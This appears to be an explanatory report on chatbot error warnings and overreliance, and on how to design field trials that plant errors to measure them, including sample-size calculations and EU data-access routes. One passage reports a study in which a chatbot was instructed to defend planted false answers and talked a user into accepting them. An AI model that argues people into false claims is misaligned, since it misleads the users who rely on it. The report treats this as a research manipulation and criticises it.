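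It is hard to predict which question a model will fail, because a model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same question, but nearly all their answers to the other three were right. A user who had tested a chatbot on those three could reasonably have trusted it with the fourth.

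How hard a question seems to the user is also a poor guide to whether the AI will get it wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and much better at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. A person who checks only the answers to questions they find hard would therefore often check correct answers and miss some of the errors.

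However, about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. A notice such as "This chatbot sometimes miscounts objects in photos" would describe questions that users can recognise, and it wouldn't appear on the many answers that involve no image.

Even then, users should look at the photo again instead of rejecting the answer. People working alone answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, lower than the five best models' scores on the full test. Someone who replaced the chatbot's answers with their own would probably do worse overall, even on questions chosen to be easy for people.

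### General warnings and targeted cues

Some people conclude that general warnings lose their value as models improve and errors become rare. Others conclude that targeted cues become more necessary, because users are less likely to catch the remaining errors unaided. The first conclusion is well supported for warnings to check everything. New users may still learn from such a warning that chatbots make mistakes, but it gives experienced users less and less reason to check.

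The second conclusion needs qualifying because people can accept fewer wrong answers from a much better model even if they stop checking. If one answer in 200 is wrong, users who check nothing accept five wrong answers in every 1,000. Targeted cues are therefore most valuable where even those five could do serious harm, as with drug doses or large payments.

When errors are this rare, even a very good detector could be wrong about most of the sentences it flags. If the detector in Kamei and colleagues' study of highlighting performed equally well on 1,000 sentences, five of which were wrong, it would flag all five errors and about 38 correct sentences. Only 12% of its flags would be right, not far above the 7.3% of drug alerts that were clinically relevant. Checking 43 sentences is still far less work than checking 1,000, but users might learn to ignore the highlights. For half its flags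 to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one correct sentence in 200.

Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts about the same patient. Similarly, a chatbot could stop flagging a claim once the user has opened its source, unless the claim or the source changes.

Employers whose staff check AI output can also plant known mistakes for them to find. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons among the real bags so that screeners regularly have something to find. A law firm could do the same with AI-drafted contracts, then remove any planted mistakes its reviewers missed. A public chatbot couldn't safely do this, because a customer like Moffatt might buy a ticket before anyone corrected the mistake.

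## How to test these formats in a field experiment

A field experiment is a randomized trial among people using the product for their own purposes in its normal setting. It can show how a warning affects someone with real work and a deadline. Most experiments with AI users can't show this because the researchers chose the tasks. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies in real settings are still rare for chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff.

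### Why published effects shrink

Published experiments often find much larger effects than the same kinds of measures have in wide use. The best evidence is *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which found that nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers, but only 1.4 points in trials by government nudge units.

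About 70% of the gap comes from selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges themselves. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows how small samples inflate published results. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group that received a nudge and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The typical government trial had 10,006 per group and could reliably detect effects as small as 0.8 points. By a rough calculation, a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would reach statistical significance in the typical academic trial only if chance raised the measured effect to at least 4.4 points. Trials with no significant result had only about a one in ten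 chance of publication, so readers mostly saw trials in which chance had raised the result.

Both sets of trials were randomized, and the comparison is between published trials and trials at scale, not strictly between the laboratory and ordinary life. A trial on a live chatbot could therefore exaggerate an effect just as badly if it were small and published only if it succeeded. Researchers also tend to expect too large an effect when they plan a trial. The typical forecaster expected the government nudges to have an effect of 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, although people who ran nudges for a living guessed about 2.

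### What to measure

To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and what people did with them. No single measure does this perfectly.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors | Whether a known mistake survives in the finished work | Planted mistakes may differ from natural ones |
| Traces of behaviour | Copying, visits to sources, follow-up questions | Careful and careless people can do the same thing |
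| Later outcomes | Exam scores, corrections, complaints | Many other things affect them |

Planting errors in a chatbot's answers is the most direct way to measure overreliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false details in the answers of a chatbot based on GPT-4, which 77 people from two universities used to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The article task had 11 planted errors and the trip task had 20, including wrong admission prices. For these two tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors left in the person's finished work.

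A browser extension also recorded what people did while they worked. In the trip task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People with low overreliance typically did so one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

A company can count copying without knowing which answers are wrong, but the count includes people who pasted a correct paragraph and so relied on it appropriately. With only 15 minutes for each task, some people may also have copied because they were short of time. Copying is an especially poor way to judge friction, because a design that made copying impossible would reduce the count to zero even if people retyped every mistake.

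People can rely too much on a chatbot even after asking it follow-up questions, which look like a sign of care. Liu and colleagues identified nine people who hesitated over an answer, questioned the chatbot about it, and still relied heavily on its wrong ranking. One participant said they discussed the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so this may happen less often with a chatbot that backs down. Even so, verifying an answer requires checking another source, not asking the same chatbot again.

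In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from ordinary chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or donated for research. When people replied to an answer that they could have checked, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed it. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked the answer up on another website and then moved on counts as accepting it. Biswas and Lin also didn't know which answers were right, so their figure shows how often people openly question a chatbot but not how often they rely on it too much.

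Later outcomes are closest to what people care about. Bastani and colleagues had to give students an exam without the chatbot to show that it had harmed their learning. In an office, researchers could count the factual corrections that editors make to finished documents. These outcomes take longer to collect, and a warning's effect on them may be hard to detect because so much else affects the quality of someone's work, so they suit a large trial better than a small one.

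Trust ratings are easier to collect but can mislead. The flattery banners lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, while the warning about political persuasion reduced influence and hardly changed trust in AI. Satisfaction ratings can mislead too. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

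Clicks on sources are real behaviour, but a change in clicks is hard to interpret. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to publishers' sites by 40% without measurably improving how people rated their search results. People may have clicked less because they had already found what they needed or because they had stopped checking. To find out which, researchers would have to test whether people ended up with the right facts. Counting clicks would also have missed much of the benefit of the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because most people never clicked on one.

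Researchers also have to measure underreliance, since a cue that made users reject everything would get a perfect score on seeded errors. The simplest way is to pair each seeded error with a correct statement of the same kind and difficulty, and record which of the two remain in the finished work.

### Planting errors without doing harm

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study planned an imaginary trip, but an office worker may send a briefing to a client the same afternoon. Deliberately adding errors to real work therefore needs stricter rules than adding them in a laboratory.

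Before people join, the researchers should tell them that some answers will contain deliberate mistakes and that the researchers will correct every one. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer supports, so they need a way to decline or leave without their manager knowing. The researchers should also keep individual scores from the employer so that it can't secretly use them to review employees' performance.

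Signing a consent form that mentions deliberate errors will make people more careful than usual. The comparison between groups remains fair because everyone reads the same form, but the overreliance rate will probably be lower than in ordinary use. The form will also make the footer look less effective than it would otherwise, since a reminder that AI makes mistakes adds little for someone who has just been told about deliberate ones. Leaving a few weeks between the form and the first seeded error would help. It would also help to have a randomly chosen group sign the same form but never receive a seeded error. If they accept natural errors about as often as everyone else, the seeded errors probably haven't changed people's behaviour much.

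Planted errors should be details that do no damage if someone believes them for an hour, such as the year of a report or the name of a committee. They should never concern health, law, money, safety or a named individual. Under this rule, researchers can't use the trial to learn how people treat an answer about a drug dose, and would have to study those decisions with simulated cases.

The last safeguard is software that catches the planted errors people miss. When a user marks a document as finished, the software can record whether the false detail is still there, correct it, and tell the user before anyone can share the document. If a user questions a planted error earlier, the assistant should admit the mistake, unlike the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' study. At the end, the researchers should give each person a full list of the planted errors with the correct facts, since someone may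 have repeated one in a meeting.

Immediate correction also teaches people to look for mistakes, so a trial with this safeguard may underestimate how much a cue would help users who never find out they were wrong.

### One trial, step by step

Suppose a large university gives its staff an AI assistant that answers questions about published reports and helps them write short briefings. Staff already use it for their own work, and researchers can check its answers against the reports. A computer randomly assigns users to four groups.

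| Group | What users see |
| --- | --- |
| No message | The answer alone |
| Footer | "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Answer-specific cue | A highlight on any sentence that a detector can't match to the report, with a link to the relevant page |
| Think-first step | A box for the user's own tentative answer, which they fill in before the assistant's answer appears |

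The highlights have to come from a real detector, with its usual misses and false alarms. If the researchers highlighted the errors they had planted, they would be testing a cue that no company could provide.

They also need to decide where to plant the errors. Blanchard and colleagues found no single experiment that compared how closely people check different kinds of content. The university could plant half of its errors in figures from charts and half in names and dates from the text. If staff caught more of one kind without help, a cue would be more useful for the other.

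Randomizing individual users gives the most information for a given number of people, but someone who sees highlights may point out a mistake to a colleague in the no-message group, which makes the two groups look more alike. If staff write briefings together, the computer should assign whole teams instead.

The trial should run for at least six weeks so that the researchers can compare the first week with the last and see whether habituation sets in. Seeded errors should stay rare throughout, at about ten per person. Someone who asks ten questions on each of 30 working days gets 300 answers, so about 3% of them would contain a seeded error. A higher rate would give more data but would make the assistant seem unreliable, and people might start checking its answers for that reason.

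Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish their main outcomes and analysis plan. The two main outcomes would be the share of seeded errors left in finished briefings and the share of matched correct statements that people removed or changed. The secondary outcomes would be the number of factual mistakes of any kind in each briefing and the time it took to write. The researchers should also commit to publishing the result whatever it is, since selective publication explains most of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos found. Someone independent should be able to stop the trial if it does harm, as the ethics board did with the hospital alert.

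Dropout can make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose each group starts with 400 people. Half are careful and accept 20% of the assistant's errors, and half are careless and accept 60%, so the average is 40%. If the think-first step changes nobody's judgment but annoys 100 of the careless people into quitting the assistant, the average among the remaining 300 is about 33%. The step appears to have cut overreliance by nearly seven points, but the drop comes entirely from careless people leaving.

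The researchers should therefore analyse everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, including people who stopped using the assistant. They can do this only if they keep collecting those people's briefings. They could also pay everyone, including those who left, to complete one short task at the end.

People who dislike the think-first step may also switch to another chatbot on their phones. They would then never see the seeded errors or repeat them in their briefings, so the step would appear to work. Counting all the factual mistakes in the briefings would show whether the other chatbot had introduced new ones. A short weekly question about which tools people used would help explain the result, though some may not admit to using a chatbot that the university hasn't approved.

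A trial of a time limit would need to measure different outcomes, such as total hours spent on all chatbots and whether people find it easier to cut down. It would also need to assign the limit at random, which the OpenAI and MIT trial did not do.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists (the power). If people accept a share *p*₁ of seeded errors without a cue and *p*₂ with one, each group needs about

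*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

observations. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the two numbers come from the 5% and the 80%. To detect a fall from 40% to 35%, *n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,466.

This formula assumes that every observation is independent. In the university trial, however, each person meets ten seeded errors, and a careless person is likely to miss several. If each person provides *m* responses and the correlation between one person's responses is *r*, researchers have to multiply the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With ten responses and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the trial needs about 4,105 observations per group, or about 411 people.

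The table shows how quickly the numbers rise for smaller effects.

| Fall in seeded errors accepted | Independent observations per group | Users per group, with ten errors each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 35% (5 points) | 1,466 | 411 |
| 40% to 36.8% (3.2 points) | 3,618 | 1,013 |
| 40% to 38.6% (1.4 points) | 19,080 | 5,342 |

The last row uses the average effect of the government nudges in percentage points. The middle row uses their average relative effect, an 8% change from the control group's level. Nobody knows which is the better guide for AI warnings, but both suggest that a trial designed to detect a five-point effect could easily miss a real one.

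The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, based partly on Biswas and Lin, who looked at whether users questioned an answer and found a correlation of 0.207 between replies in the same conversation. But people may behave differently from one conversation to the next, and questioning an answer isn't the same as rejecting it. A small pilot could produce a better estimate. If the true correlation were 0.4, the five-point trial would need about 674 people per group instead of 411.

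Planting more errors would not reduce the required sample size much. With 20 errors per person instead of 10, the trial would still need about 352 people per group, because the extra errors mostly provide more information about the same people.

Four groups of 411 make 1,644 people. If a fifth of them provided no usable data, the university would have to recruit about 2,055. Comparing each of three formats with no message also raises the risk that at least one will appear to work by chance, and a standard correction for this would require about a third more people. Assigning whole teams would require even more. If colleagues' responses had a correlation of just 0.05, a trial with teams of ten would need about 1,070 people per group.

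The same trial could miss a rise in underreliance that affects more than ten times as many answers as a five-point fall in overreliance. With 411 people per group and ten correct statements each, it could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 13.3% in the share of correct statements that people reject, but not a smaller rise. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time. Among 1,000 answers, a five-point fall in overreliance would keep people from accepting two or three wrong ones, while a 3.3-point rise in underreliance would lead them to reject about 31 right ones. The researchers should therefore plan the trial around underreliance as well, unless missing a right answer does people very little harm.

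### When other designs work better

A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes the message each time instead of assigning each person to a group. The same user might see a highlight on one doubtful answer and none on the next. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between careful and careless people matter much less. If every user met five seeded errors with the cue and five without, about 235 people in total could be enough to detect the five-point fall, compared with 822 in two separate groups.

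This design suits brief cues on particular answers, such as highlights, because their effect should be mostly immediate. It doesn't suit a footer or a lesson about AI, because people would remember the message after it was gone. Highlights can also have a lasting effect if users come to assume that any answer without one is safe. This would make highlights look better in the trial, because users would have become less careful with answers that lack them. Comparing these users with a separate group that never sees highlights would show whether this had happened.

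In a *staggered rollout*, every team eventually gets the new format, starting on a randomly chosen date. Employers who refuse to withhold a safety feature from anyone may accept a delay of a few weeks. Researchers compare teams that have the feature with teams still waiting in the same week, so an update to the AI model affects both groups. Once the last team has started, no comparison group remains, so the design is poor at showing whether an effect lasts.

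Laws and legal settlements could also start on staggered dates, but usually don't. In August 2026, Meta agreed in a legal settlement, subject to court approval, to introduce default time limits for US teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to independently establish whether such measures work. If Meta introduced the limits in a random order of states, outside researchers could fairly compare states with and without them, rather than having only the before-and-after figure they would get if the limits started everywhere on one day.

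*Browser extensions* let researchers run an experiment without the chatbot company's help. An extension can hide the company's footer, add a highlight or delay an answer for a random half of its users, and record what they do next. It can also follow people who switch to another chatbot in the same browser. But it usually misses phone apps, and people who agree to install one may be unusually interested in the subject. It could also collect very private conversations, though for many purposes researchers don't need the words themselves. Liu and colleagues' extension, for example, recorded the length of copied text.

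### Who can grant access

A university or an employer can approve a trial of its own assistant, and researchers can build an assistant on a commercial model, as Liu and colleagues did. These trials can include deliberate errors because someone can correct the finished work. However, few employers have the roughly 21,000 users that a four-group trial would need to detect a 1.4-point effect.

Chatbot companies have more than enough users for a trial, but they can't safely plant errors in the public's answers. The two kinds of trial could be combined. A university trial would show which behaviours, such as editing a pasted answer or opening the linked page, best predict whether people catch planted errors. A company could then measure those behaviours among millions of users and have experts check a random sample of real answers for errors. Any agreement with a company should give the researchers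 the right to publish whatever they find. Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study its platforms, the following year.

European law offers access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

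Vetted researchers will then be able to request internal data to study such risks and whether the company's remedies work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data they can request, including the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. If OpenAI has tested whether its break reminders shorten sessions, a vetted researcher could ask for the results.

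The law gives researchers a right to data but not a right to run experiments. A company can also answer that the data don't exist, as OpenAI could if it never tested its reminders. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is not yet clear whether the law also covers ordinary chats without a web search. Researchers who haven't been vetted can use only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which might show them the wording of a warning but not how users respond to it.

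Applications have been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes an application that researchers filed on October 28, 2025, the day the system opened. They learned on February 19, 2026, that they had failed five of the seven criteria, partly because they hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20 and that none had received any data. By September, though, one group, AlgorithmWatch, was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. A team that wants data on ChatGPT's warnings should allow many months for its application, and could run a university trial in the meantime.
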